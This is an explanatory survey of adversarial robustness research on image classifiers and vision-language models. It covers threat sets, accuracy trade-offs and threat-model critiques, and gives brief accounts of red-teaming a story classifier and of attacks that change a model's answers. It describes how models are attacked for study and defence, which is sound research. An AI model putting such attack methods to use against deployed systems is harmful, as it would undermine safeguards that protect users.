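Every classifier for this task faces a trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. Without an attack, inputs where x₁ is 1 but the weak numbers point to −1 come almost entirely from the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong, so a classifier has to rely on the weak numbers to be more than 95% accurate. But an attacker can produce the same pattern in any of the 95% of cases where x₁ is right, and relying on the weak numbers then gives the wrong answer. Since 95/5 = 19, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ can have a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% ordinary accuracy the limit is 19%, and at 96% it is 76%. More training data doesn't raise the limit, because it follows from the task itself.

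Yang and colleagues object that the task doesn't resemble real image data. Its two classes overlap completely, since any list of weak numbers could in principle come from either class. The bound also applies only if the attacker can move each number by the full distance between the class averages. In the datasets they measured, the classes are separate, and the usual limits on the attacker's changes are much smaller than the gaps between classes.

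Even within the task, the attacker may have changed the correct label. Suppose y is 1 and x₁ is 1, and the attacker shifts the weak numbers to point to −1. For someone who sees only the altered input, x₁ favors the label 1 by 19 to 1, but the weak numbers typically favor −1 by about 66 million to 1. For an unaltered input with these values, −1 would almost certainly be right. If "correct label" means the most probable label for the numbers in the altered input, the attack has changed it, and the accurate classifier is right to change its prediction. The conflict between accuracy and robustness then comes from defining robustness by the old label, and using the error-region criterion would remove that conflict. Suggala and colleagues' proof that accuracy and their strict form of robustness are compatible also supports this view.

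If the label instead records what was in front of the camera, it is still 1, and the attacker has falsified most of the evidence. The conflict then comes from the task itself, because the most informative evidence is also the easiest to falsify. Tsipras and colleagues intend this reading, since they treat small changes as ones that people would ignore. It is also the natural reading for most photographs at k = 8, because people still see the original object.

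People seem to be proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile clues that people ignore. A robust network would have to give up those clues and the accuracy they bring.

On CIFAR-10, however, much of the loss in accuracy has turned out to be avoidable. Four years after Yang and colleagues' experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a much larger network on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. It labels 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, about the same as Yang and colleagues' undefended network, and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The best undefended networks now label close to 100% of unaltered images correctly, about six points more.

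## Harmless changes outside the ball and other sets of allowed changes

An L-infinity limit can allow changes that alter what people see, as Sharif and colleagues found, but it also excludes many that don't. Shifting a checkerboard with one-pixel squares by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L-infinity distance is 255, the largest possible, yet the two pictures look the same. Brightening a photograph evenly by 20 levels gives a distance of 20, well outside the usual ball for k = 8. A classifier could therefore have perfect robust accuracy at k = 8 and still fail when the camera moves slightly or the light gets brighter.

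### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that two images can look alike without being close in such a distance, although researchers often define looking alike by that closeness. They tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each test image they tried 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, and counted the image as correct only if the classifier labelled every version correctly.

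| Classifier | Unaltered | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained against L-infinity attacks | 98.7% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 80.2% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |

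L-infinity training hardly helped on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it made the classifier much worse at handling shifts. A 30-degree rotation is easy to notice, so the last two columns include changes that most people wouldn't call small. But few people would dispute that a shift of at most 3 pixels is small, and it lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Even a single rotation and shift chosen at random, without an attacker, lowered that classifier's accuracy to 60.9%.

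Rotating a picture cuts off its corners, which might explain some of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier trained on such pictures still got only 6.6% right in the worst case.

Gradient search works poorly for these attacks because the loss has many low peaks where the search gets stuck. It left the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 62.7% accuracy, while trying ten random combinations left it with 20.1%. The attacker has only three numbers to choose, so trying a whole grid of values is practical, which it never is for the L-infinity ball. Training on the worst of ten random combinations raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.8% to 69.2%. With a wider range of training rotations and a majority vote over several randomly moved copies of the input, it reached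 82%.

### One colour function for the whole picture

Laidlaw and Feizi, in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), propose a set of allowed changes that includes even brightening. The attacker chooses one function f and applies it to the colour of every pixel:

(x₁, …, x_n) → (f(x₁), …, f(x_n)).

Here each xᵢ is a whole colour, made of three numbers. Pixels that started with the same colour still match after the change, so outlines and shading tend to survive even when the colours move a long way. To keep the change inconspicuous, no colour may move by more than a set amount, and similar colours must move in similar ways. If the greens get lighter, for example, the yellow-greens do too. The attack works best in CIELUV, a colour scale on which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. With ordinary red, green and blue values, it produced visible patches of bright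 green.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Bending" is an attack that moves parts of the picture slightly, and TRADES is a training method designed to resist changes that an attacker adds to each pixel.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity, k = 8 | Recolouring | Recolouring, bending and L-infinity together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity | 84.8% | 30.6% | 50.6% | 2.2% |
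| Against recolouring | 88.7% | 5.7% | 45.8% | 0.2% |
| Against all three together | 88.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 53.6% | 59.2% | 5.7% |

Training against L-infinity attacks also gives some robustness to recolouring. The network trained this way withstood recolouring slightly better than the network trained against recolouring. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that this is because both attacks change pixels without moving them, whereas bending moves features. Turning pictures grey before classifying them doesn't help, because the attacker can still change their brightness. A network that classified greyed pictures kept only 4.1% accuracy under recolouring.

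Combining two sets of changes can allow changes that neither set allows alone. Suppose an attacker may darken a whole grey picture by 10% and then change each pixel by up to 8 levels. Two pixels at level 200 can become 188 and 180. An L-infinity limit of 8 rules this out because the second pixel has moved 20 levels. No single function of brightness could have produced it either, because the two pixels started at the same level and now differ. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that such cases always exist if the picture has at least one pixel that isn't too dark (here, above level 80).

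A colour function changes only colours, so it can't shift or rotate a picture. It can also change the correct label when classes depend on colour, as with ripe and unripe tomatoes. The attack penalises functions that break the rule about similar colours but doesn't exclude them, so the set of pictures it searches has no exact boundary.

### Several sets at once

If each set of changes misses something, one could require robustness to several sets. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) let the attacker choose a change from any of several sets for each image. Including a set with an L1 limit allows strong marks on a few pixels, and including a list of rotations and shifts allows movement. However, robustness to one set can rule out robustness to another.

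They prove this for the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, where an L-infinity change of 0.06 can reverse the sign of the average of the 10,000 weak numbers but not the sign of x₁. An L1 change of 2 can turn x₁ from 1 to −1, but it can move the average of the weak numbers by at most 0.0002, which is negligible.

No classifier can avoid this problem. Suppose the L-infinity attacker takes an input with label 1 and makes its weak numbers look like those of label −1, while the L1 attacker takes an input with label −1 and sets x₁ as it would be for label 1. The two altered inputs follow the same distribution, so a classifier can't distinguish them, and any gain in accuracy on one label means an equal loss on the other. Its error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

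Results on real pictures were less extreme. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an L-infinity limit of 4 levels, an L1 limit of 2,000 levels (enough to turn seven pixel values from black to white), and rotations and shifts similar to those of Engstrom and colleagues. The last row of the table shows the result a single network would get if it matched the specialist for each attack, which is the best one could hope for.

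| Training | Accuracy against L-infinity or L1 | Accuracy against L-infinity or rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other set only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Ideal without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The loss from covering two sets was about 5 points. On MNIST, a network trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks got only about 50%, partly because its training had gone wrong. Most MNIST pixels are black, and the network learned to ignore any pixel darker than its L-infinity limit. An L1 or L2 attacker may brighten a pixel past that threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses it. The gradient attacks used in training therefore failed, while attacks that don't use gradients succeeded.

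An attacker can also mix the sets, using part of the allowed change for a rotation and the rest for pixel changes. This lowered the accuracy of the jointly trained CIFAR-10 network from 65.7% to 56.0%, and that of the jointly trained MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%. A union of sets should therefore include these mixtures too, but the computation required for training already grows in proportion to the number of sets.

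### Wasserstein distance

A single distance might cover movement without a list. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat brightness like sand that the attacker carries from one pixel to another. They scale the picture so that its brightness adds up to 1. A transport plan Π states how much brightness Πᵢⱼ goes from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns x into x′:

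W(x, x′) = the smallest possible sum of Πᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ.

A limit of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two. Moving an object slightly therefore counts as a small change, whereas spreading a faint grey over distant parts of the picture counts as a large one, which is the opposite of L-infinity.

At that limit, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3%. The accuracy of a network proved robust to L-infinity changes of up to 2 levels fell only from 66% to 61%, and a network trained against the Wasserstein attack still had 76% accuracy.

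However, the limit of 0.1 is too small to include the changes that motivate the distance. Shifting the one-pixel checkerboard or a handwritten digit on a black background by one pixel gives a distance of 1, ten times the limit, because all of the brightness has to move that far. Brightening an image isn't possible at any limit, because moving brightness around never adds any.

The computation is also heavy. For a single colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture, the plan has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or about a million. Wong and colleagues reduced this to about 25,600 entries by allowing brightness to move only within a 5-by-5 neighbourhood. They could still only approximate the step that brings an image back inside the limit.

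Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) showed in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* that this approximation weakened the attack. They took two random lists of numbers 0.797 apart and used the earlier method to bring one within 0.5 of the other. The final distance should have been 0.5, but it was between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the method's settings, so part of the allowed change went unused. With an exact method, they cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at a limit of 0.005, compared with 65.6% under the earlier attack. The figures of 61% and 76% are therefore probably much too high.

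Proofs of robustness are even harder, because many verifiers begin with a separate range for each pixel. An average pixel holds about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 channel's brightness, so moving all of it to neighbouring pixels changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of only about 0.001. Filling the pixel from its neighbours takes only slightly more. Any single pixel can be changed this way, so the verifier has to start with nearly the full range from black to white for every pixel, and it can't prove anything from ranges that wide. Wong and colleagues call this a fundamental obstacle.

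### Learned perceptual distances

People's judgements could also supply the measure. LPIPS, a distance from 2018, compares how a neural network responds to two pictures:

1. Run each picture through a fixed image classifier and record the outputs of its internal layers.
2. At every position in a layer, rescale the outputs so that their Euclidean length is 1, and then adjust for the size of the layer.
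3. Join the results into one long list φ(x) for each picture, and take the Euclidean distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS to limit how much an attacker can change an image. The researchers asked people online how noticeable seven kinds of changes were, including pixel noise, bending and recolouring, and found that LPIPS matched their answers well for all seven. A single limit on LPIPS can therefore cover changes that otherwise need separate limits.

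Training against this broader set made the network more robust to attacks not used in training. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, an image counted only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks: L-infinity, L2, bending, recolouring and a change to the JPEG compression. The network trained with LPIPS scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. However, an attack designed for the LPIPS limit still cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4%.

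The pictures within an LPIPS limit form an irregular set. No formula gives the nearest allowed picture, so attacks approximate it, and most proof methods don't apply. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) avoids part of the difficulty by using a simpler classifier, which gives each picture the label of the closest stored example. If a picture is 0.4 from an example of its own class and 0.6 from the nearest example of any other class, no change smaller than 0.1 can alter the label, because a change can shrink the 0.2 gap between those distances by at most twice its own size.

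Muthukumar and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A learned distance is itself a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too, for example by making it give a small distance for a large change. *LipSim* (2023) offers a distance with a guarantee against this. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing one picture by a Euclidean length r changes its measured distance to any other picture by at most r.

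The guarantee is weak for changes to the whole picture. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 8 levels gives a Euclidean length of about 12. *LipSim* compares pictures by the angle between two lists of features, so its distance can't vary by more than 2, and a bound of 12 adds no information.

### A limit that depends on the image and the direction

The simplest way to fit the limit to the image is to give each image its own radius, such as half the distance to the nearest image with a different correct label. This prevents balls around images of different classes from overlapping, but each ball still allows changes of the same size in every direction. Muthukumar and colleagues show why this is a problem with a photograph of a rose hip. Strong noise, motion blur and extra colour saturation each change some pixel value by 240 levels, and the fruit stays recognisable.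 Another change of the same L-infinity size turns the photograph into an image of a different class. No radius can therefore allow the first three changes and exclude the fourth.

Their measure, projected displacement, asks how far a change goes towards another class. A direction u from image x is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. Let g(x, u) be the distance from x to the point where that happens. The threat of a change δ is

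threat(x, δ) = the largest value of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u,

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves along u. Suppose the only unsafe direction from a cat photograph leads towards a truck, and the correct label changes after 5 units. A change of 4 units straight towards the truck has a threat of 4/5 = 0.8. At an angle of 60 degrees, it moves only 2 units towards the truck, so its threat is 0.4. At a right angle or in the opposite direction, its threat is zero. From another cat photograph, where the label changes after only 3 units, the first change would have a threat of 1.33.

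Muthukumar and colleagues prove that an image's correct label never changes within a projected displacement threat of 1. Requiring robustness at every image within this limit therefore doesn't conflict with labelling images correctly, whereas it can under an L-infinity limit.

Computing this exactly requires knowing where the correct label changes, so the practical version estimates it from training images. For each image, it takes 50 representatives of every other class and treats the direction towards each as unsafe. It sets g to half the distance to the representative, because the correct label must change somewhere before the image reaches it. On ImageNet this gives 49,950 directions per image. The allowed set is convex, and doubling a change doubles its threat, so existing attacks can use the measure easily. The measure requires the correct label of the original image but no network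 trained on human judgements.

To test it, they applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For harmful changes, they used the difference between two photographs of different classes. Many corruptions were as large in L-infinity distance as the harmful changes, so no L-infinity limit separated the two. Projected displacement separated most of them, about as well as DreamSim, a learned distance tuned on many human judgements. It assigned low threat to blur and noise and high threat to the strongest weather effects, which hide much of the picture.

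However, the difference between two whole photographs only roughly approximates a harmful change, and an attacker would look for something subtler. The measure also assigns zero threat to any change at right angles to all 49,950 unsafe directions, however large the change is and whatever it does to the picture. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so there are at least 100,578 independent directions of this kind.

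Muthukumar and colleagues also attacked six networks from RobustBench with an L-infinity limit of 16 levels, then projected each attacked image onto the set that their measure allows. The projection raised robust accuracy for all six. The best network rose from 25% to 32%, and the worst rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking one of the others. They took this as a sign that the projection had removed harmful changes.

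The rise is weak evidence of that, because almost any smaller set would raise the score. Read literally, their formula also limits the threat to 16/255, or about 0.06, instead of 1. The stricter limit would explain the result, since a limit of 1 would rarely matter here. If two photographs differ by 80 levels at every pixel value, moving one of them 16 levels towards the other covers a fifth of the distance, which is a threat of 0.4. Their attack also didn't search within the new set, and one that did could lower the scores again.

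The measure can use other knowledge about the task. One version ignores everything outside the main object. This reduced the threat of one change to the background from 1.4 to 0 and raised that of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. Another version weights the directions by how similar the classes are. Neither version changed the six networks' scores much, which surprised the researchers.

### When the attacker chooses the measure after training

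A designer may train a classifier against one measure of distance and face an attacker who uses another. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) construct a task and prove that, for this task, a small classifier can be robust under any one measure its designer knows beforehand, but no small classifier is robust if the attacker chooses the measure later.

In a small version of the task, each input consists of three encrypted copies of the correct label, which is 0 or 1. Each copy has its own very long key. Under the measure of change, altering either of the two protected copies uses the attacker's whole budget, whereas altering the remaining copy uses only a third of it.

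If the designer knows which copies the measure protects, the classifier can store the key to a protected copy, decrypt that copy and always be right. But suppose the classifier has room for only one key, and the attacker picks the measure after that key is chosen. The attacker can pick a measure that leaves the matching copy unprotected, then replace that copy with an encryption of the opposite label. The classifier can't decrypt the other two copies, so it gets the answer wrong. A classifier with all three keys could decrypt every copy and take a majority vote, which would be right under every measure in the class.

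The full version has n copies, each with a key of length ℓ. A classifier of size ℓ is enough for one known measure, and one of size n × ℓ is enough for all of them. But the attacker can defeat any classifier smaller than half of n × ℓ. With n = 10,000 and ℓ = 10 billion, the required size rises from 10¹⁰ to at least 5 × 10¹³, though the paper's own illustration gives a lower figure, 2.5 × 10¹². The attacker finds out which keys the classifier holds by altering one copy at a time and checking whether the answers change.

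The argument would fail if a classifier could work with only fragments of many keys, and ordinary encryption doesn't exclude this. Döttling and colleagues therefore need an encryption scheme in which anyone who can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 even slightly better than by guessing must hold enough information to reconstruct the entire key. The keys are random, so nobody can compress them. The researchers show how to build such a scheme if no efficient program can solve certain standard mathematical problems, such as learning with errors. Encrypting a label requires only a short public key, so the attacker can forge copies without knowing any secrets.

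It follows that robustness under one measure doesn't in general imply any robustness under another, and that no training method can provide this second kind of robustness for every task while keeping the classifier small. We can infer little about photographs from this result, because nothing in a photograph obviously works like a set of encrypted labels. For photographs, how much robustness carries over depends on the pair of measures. Training CIFAR-10 networks against L-infinity attacks raised their accuracy under recolouring from 3.0% to 50.6%, but raised their accuracy under rotations and shifts only from 2.8% to 6.0%.

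### Would a perfect similarity measure already be a classifier?

One objection to the whole search for a better measure is that identifying exactly which changes are harmless would seem to require already knowing what every picture shows, which would leave no classification task to protect. The proof by Tramèr and colleagues that a certain kind of distance is as hard to find as a perfect classifier seems to support this. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives such a distance, for instance one under which two images are close whenever they have the same label.

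The proof relies on the strong premise that the distance places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A black cat on a sofa would have to be closer to a white cat in the snow than to a black dog on the same sofa. Visual similarity doesn't meet this premise. For a limit on attackers, it is enough that any two images within the limit of each other have the same correct label.

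A rule can meet this weaker condition and still be useless as a classifier. L-infinity distance with k = 1 very nearly meets it for photographs, but it can't classify them, because a new photograph is almost never within one level of a labelled one. Similarly, someone who can't tell a cat from a truck can still know that shifting a picture by one pixel doesn't change its subject.

The objection applies again if the measure must accept every harmless change as well as reject every harmful one. If a measure did this for small changes at every possible image, and small harmless steps connected the images of each class, one could classify any unlabelled picture by taking such steps until reaching a labelled one. The exact form of projected displacement has the same problem because it requires the boundaries between correct labels. Practical measures avoid this problem by being incomplete or sometimes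 wrong. A list of rotations leaves out recolouring, and 50 representatives per class miss some of the ways a picture can become something else.

Learned distances are a less clear case, because LPIPS relies on a network trained to classify. Even so, judging similarity and classifying images are different abilities. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) found that as classifiers become more accurate, they judge similarity better up to a point and then worse. AlexNet is far less accurate than later classifiers, but it still matches people's judgements of similarity better than any earlier pixel-based measure.

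## Attackers who are not limited to small changes

Every robustness test so far gives the attacker an image and limits how far the attacker may move from it. Real attackers may face no such limit, and some have no original image. Security researchers describe an attacker's situation in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that the usual tests match hardly any realistic threat model. Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped to introduce L-infinity limits four years earlier.

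Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in more than fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a random image from the data, may change it within a fixed distance, and wins if the classifier makes a mistake. They wanted papers to state who the attacker is, including whether any error helps or only a particular one, and whether the attacker knows the network's inner workings or only sees its answers. It also matters who moves first, because a defender who has already seen an attack can train on examples of it.

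Most of their argument concerns the inputs an attacker may submit. They distinguish five cases.

| Type of input | Original image | What the input must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | given | a person can see no difference | none found |
| Content-preserving change | given | it still shows the same content | an illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | attacker's choice | it looks real to a person | a disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
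| Content-constrained input | attacker's choice | it carries a certain kind of content | spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | attacker's choice | nothing | unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

### The argument against the ball as a security test

An attacker who wants driverless cars to run a stop sign cares about misclassification only as a way to make that happen. Knocking the sign over works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning, whereas a subtle alteration takes expertise and may fail in different light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. A more robust classifier provides little protection if an attacker can reach the goal more easily without causing a labelling error.

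Attackers can often choose which image to start from. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Training for robustness often makes this attack easier. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, such training raised the error rate on unaltered test images from 6.19% to 16.49%. An attacker who submits random test images would therefore need about 16 tries on average against the ordinary network and about six against the robust one.

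Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if nobody could see the change, and found none. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one. For example, a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can spray the number plate with a coating meant to overexpose photographs, which would also stop a person from reading the plate in the pictures.

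People who alter images to protect them are a better example. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists protective uses of small changes, such as hiding faces from recognition systems and keeping pictures out of AI training. Someone who publishes a portrait starts from a given image and wants friends to see the same portrait. The L-infinity ball fits this situation fairly well, although many people would probably accept a faint visible pattern in return for better protection.

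Viewers pay to watch a boxing fight, and someone streams it illegally to people who haven't paid. A program compares streams with the original broadcast and shuts down any that match. The pirate succeeds whenever the program fails to match the illegal stream to the broadcast. The pirate can't choose a different fight, so the attack has to start from a given original. But the pirate's viewers want the attack to succeed and will put up with tricks that pirates already use, such as a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording filmed from a television screen.

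Suppose a verifier had proved the program locally robust at k = 8 for every frame of the broadcast. The pirate would still have no reason to keep every pixel value within 8 levels of the original. A black border over a bright part of the picture changes some pixel values by more than 200 levels, so the proof wouldn't cover it.

This is a strong argument against claiming that robustness in the ball makes a system secure, but a weaker one for judging security by ordinary accuracy. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on the second point. They thought that a classifier with more errors among its possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow answered that how easily an attacker can find the errors matters more. The images that the fast gradient sign method produces have zero volume in the space of images, yet against most undefended networks the method finds an error almost every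 time.

The choice between an accurate network and a robust one depends on how often attacks occur. Goodfellow compared two ImageNet networks and found that the more robust one made more errors on ordinary images but fewer on attacked ones, so it made fewer errors overall only if at least 7.1% of its inputs were adversarial. That figure applies to one particular attack within an L-infinity limit, and a stronger attack could change it.

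### Goodfellow's broader definition

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a model to make a mistake. They took this definition from a 2017 blog post that Goodfellow co-wrote.

An attacker does not have to make a small change or start from an existing image. Goodfellow deliberately looked for a strange setting and photographed an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Goodfellow counts the photograph as an adversarial example.

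A mistake is a departure from correct behaviour, which may differ from what people perceive. People fall for optical illusions, and a machine could in principle be harder to fool. Human labels are often the best available evidence of the correct answer, but a picture that fools both people and a classifier still causes a mistake under this definition. The definition is close to the error-region criterion, which compares the new prediction with the correct label of the changed image.

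Failed attempts also count as adversarial examples. If only successful attempts counted, every classifier would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples. Counting failures lets researchers report that a classifier got, say, 30% of them wrong. The k-adversarial definition includes only successful attempts, so researchers who use it have to count the original images that have at least one such example.

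The two definitions therefore disagree in both directions.

| Case | k-adversarial example? | Adversarial in Goodfellow's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker changes a photograph within the limit, and a correct label becomes wrong | yes | yes |
| An attacker changes a photograph within the limit, but the label stays correct | no | yes, a failed attempt |
| Camera noise within the limit changes the label | yes | no, nobody designed it |
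| Someone photographs an apple in a mesh bag to confuse a classifier | no, there is no original to compare it with | yes |

### "Adversarial example" in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, often use the term "adversarial example" even more broadly. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) use a rule c(x, y) to define whether output y is a catastrophe in response to input x. They look for any input that leads to a catastrophe, whether or not it resembles another input, and don't count ordinary errors.

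The researchers used a sentence that injures a character in a story as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to reject it if it introduced or worsened an injury. Hired writers then looked for injuries that the classifier would miss. Some wrote passages from scratch. Others edited passages that already contained an injury, lowering the classifier's score while keeping the injury. The editing task resembles an attack on an image classifier because it starts from an original whose correct label must stay the same, but the writers could make edits of any size.

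With a strict threshold, the first version of the classifier reduced the share of injurious sentences on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Training on the writers' examples halved the rate at which writers with software assistance could produce new failures, but made no measurable difference on ordinary stories because failures there were already very rare.

The wider use of "adversarial example" has confused readers who knew the term from image classification. One reader reported repeatedly expecting a small change that alters a label, and having to remember that the term meant something else. The confusion matters because results about one kind of example don't settle questions about the other. A vision system may switch between two dog breeds when no pixel changes by more than one intensity level, yet never cause a serious failure. A system that is locally robust at every photograph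 in its test set may still fail disastrously on an unusual scene.

### In defence of the ball

The L-infinity definition is easier to apply than any of the broader ones. A computer needs only the two images and the classifier to check a claimed k-adversarial example, and two laboratories will nearly always agree on the result. Nobody has to judge whether a picture looks suspicious or whether a mistake is serious.

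This precision also helps expose false claims. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than reported, and they treat this cycle as a warning about the ball. The cycle can equally count in the ball's favour, because the defences' proponents had claimed that certain images did not exist, and critics produced them. A claim to resist all "non-suspicious" inputs would be much harder to refute, since its defenders could always reply that the attacker's picture looked suspicious.

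The ball is also easy to use, because researchers can copy the original image's label instead of asking people to label every changed image. Goodfellow calls it a "toy game", but also compares it to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient.

Finally, a failure at small k is informative even if no attacker would exploit it. If changing each pixel value by one level changes a network's label from "cat" to "truck", while everyone still sees a cat, then the network isn't computing what people compute when they recognise cats. High accuracy on test photographs had hidden that difference. One example is enough to show it, without any assumption about anyone's motives. Gilmer and colleagues accept such scientific reasons for studying small changes, and their complaint is about papers that claim to improve security.

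Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for studying exactly defined problems by comparing attacks on image classifiers with later research on language models. The image attacks had a clear goal, a limit such as 8 levels and a simple score. Researchers studying language models often ask whether an attacker can obtain "harmful" text by any means, which is closer to real security but leaves both the goal and the limit vague. The paper notes that even the narrower image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and argues that researchers who can't make progress on exact problems are unlikely to make progress on vaguer ones. It also acknowledges the reply that researchers have finally turned to the problems that matter.

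### Whether robustness in the ball spreads

Defenders often call robustness in the ball necessary but not sufficient for wider robustness. This is logically correct for some attackers. Consider an attacker who can change a cat photograph in any way that keeps the cat recognisable. If k is small enough, every k-mutated image of the photograph still shows a recognisable cat, so the attacker can make all of them. A classifier that mislabels any image in the ball is therefore not robust against this attacker.

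The same reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who can't set individual pixel values. An attacker who can only put stickers on a road sign can't produce most of the images in the ball, so a classifier could resist every sticker and still have 1-adversarial examples.

Even where robustness inside the L-infinity ball is necessary, training for it may be a poor way to achieve broader robustness. Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method would solve the problem inside the ball and also work on images that are harder to test. By 2018 he called the outcome disappointing, because the best methods trained directly on the measure being tested and their robustness did not extend beyond it.

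Gilmer and colleagues used larger changes to attack a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST digits. At the time, nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged, and altered the background without limit. The digits stayed easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, and half the time it caused an error within six tries. They point out that the network was never designed for such changes, so the result shows a failure to generalise but doesn't refute Mądry and colleagues' original claim.

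MNIST is an extreme case. The CIFAR-10 experiments on recolouring and rotation showed that L-infinity training can help a lot against one kind of change outside the ball and hardly at all against another. The logical claim is sound for attackers who control pixel values, but the evidence is patchy for the practical claim that work on the ball leads to wider robustness.

### When the answer is text

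Many current systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in sentences. The limit on changes to pixel values still applies to them, but "the predicted label changes" no longer has a clear meaning. "A cat on a sofa" and "a sofa with a cat on it" are different strings with the same content. Many models also generate their words partly at random, so they can give different replies to the same picture. If any difference between replies counted, even an unaltered picture could qualify as an adversarial example.

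Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give a general formula that shows which part has to change:

δ*(x) = the largest value of d_out(f(x), f(x′)) over all allowed x′.

d_out measures how different two outputs are. For a classifier, we can set it to 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. If the allowed inputs are those in the ball, δ*(x) is 1 exactly when x has a k-adversarial example. A model that answers in text requires a different d_out, and neither counting different letters nor comparing strings captures meaning.

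Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, explain that treating every possible reply as its own class doesn't work because replies of 20 word pieces, with a vocabulary of 32,000, would give about 10⁹⁰ classes. They suggest three ways to reduce the number. A judge, usually another language model, can sort replies into harmful and harmless, or group replies with the same meaning. If the model controls a robot, its possible commands can be the classes.

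*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between the probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs and the verdict someone draws from them. An attack may shift the probabilities noticeably without changing the verdict, just as a classifier can become less confident without changing its label.

### Criteria that replace a change of label

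The criterion depends on the task. An attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) changes a model's description from "a military tank" to "an ambulance", which is clearly a different answer. When the attacker had to obtain a specific answer chosen in advance, success rates generally rose with the pixel limit, but they stayed around 2% at every limit for one model, Phi-3.5-Vision.

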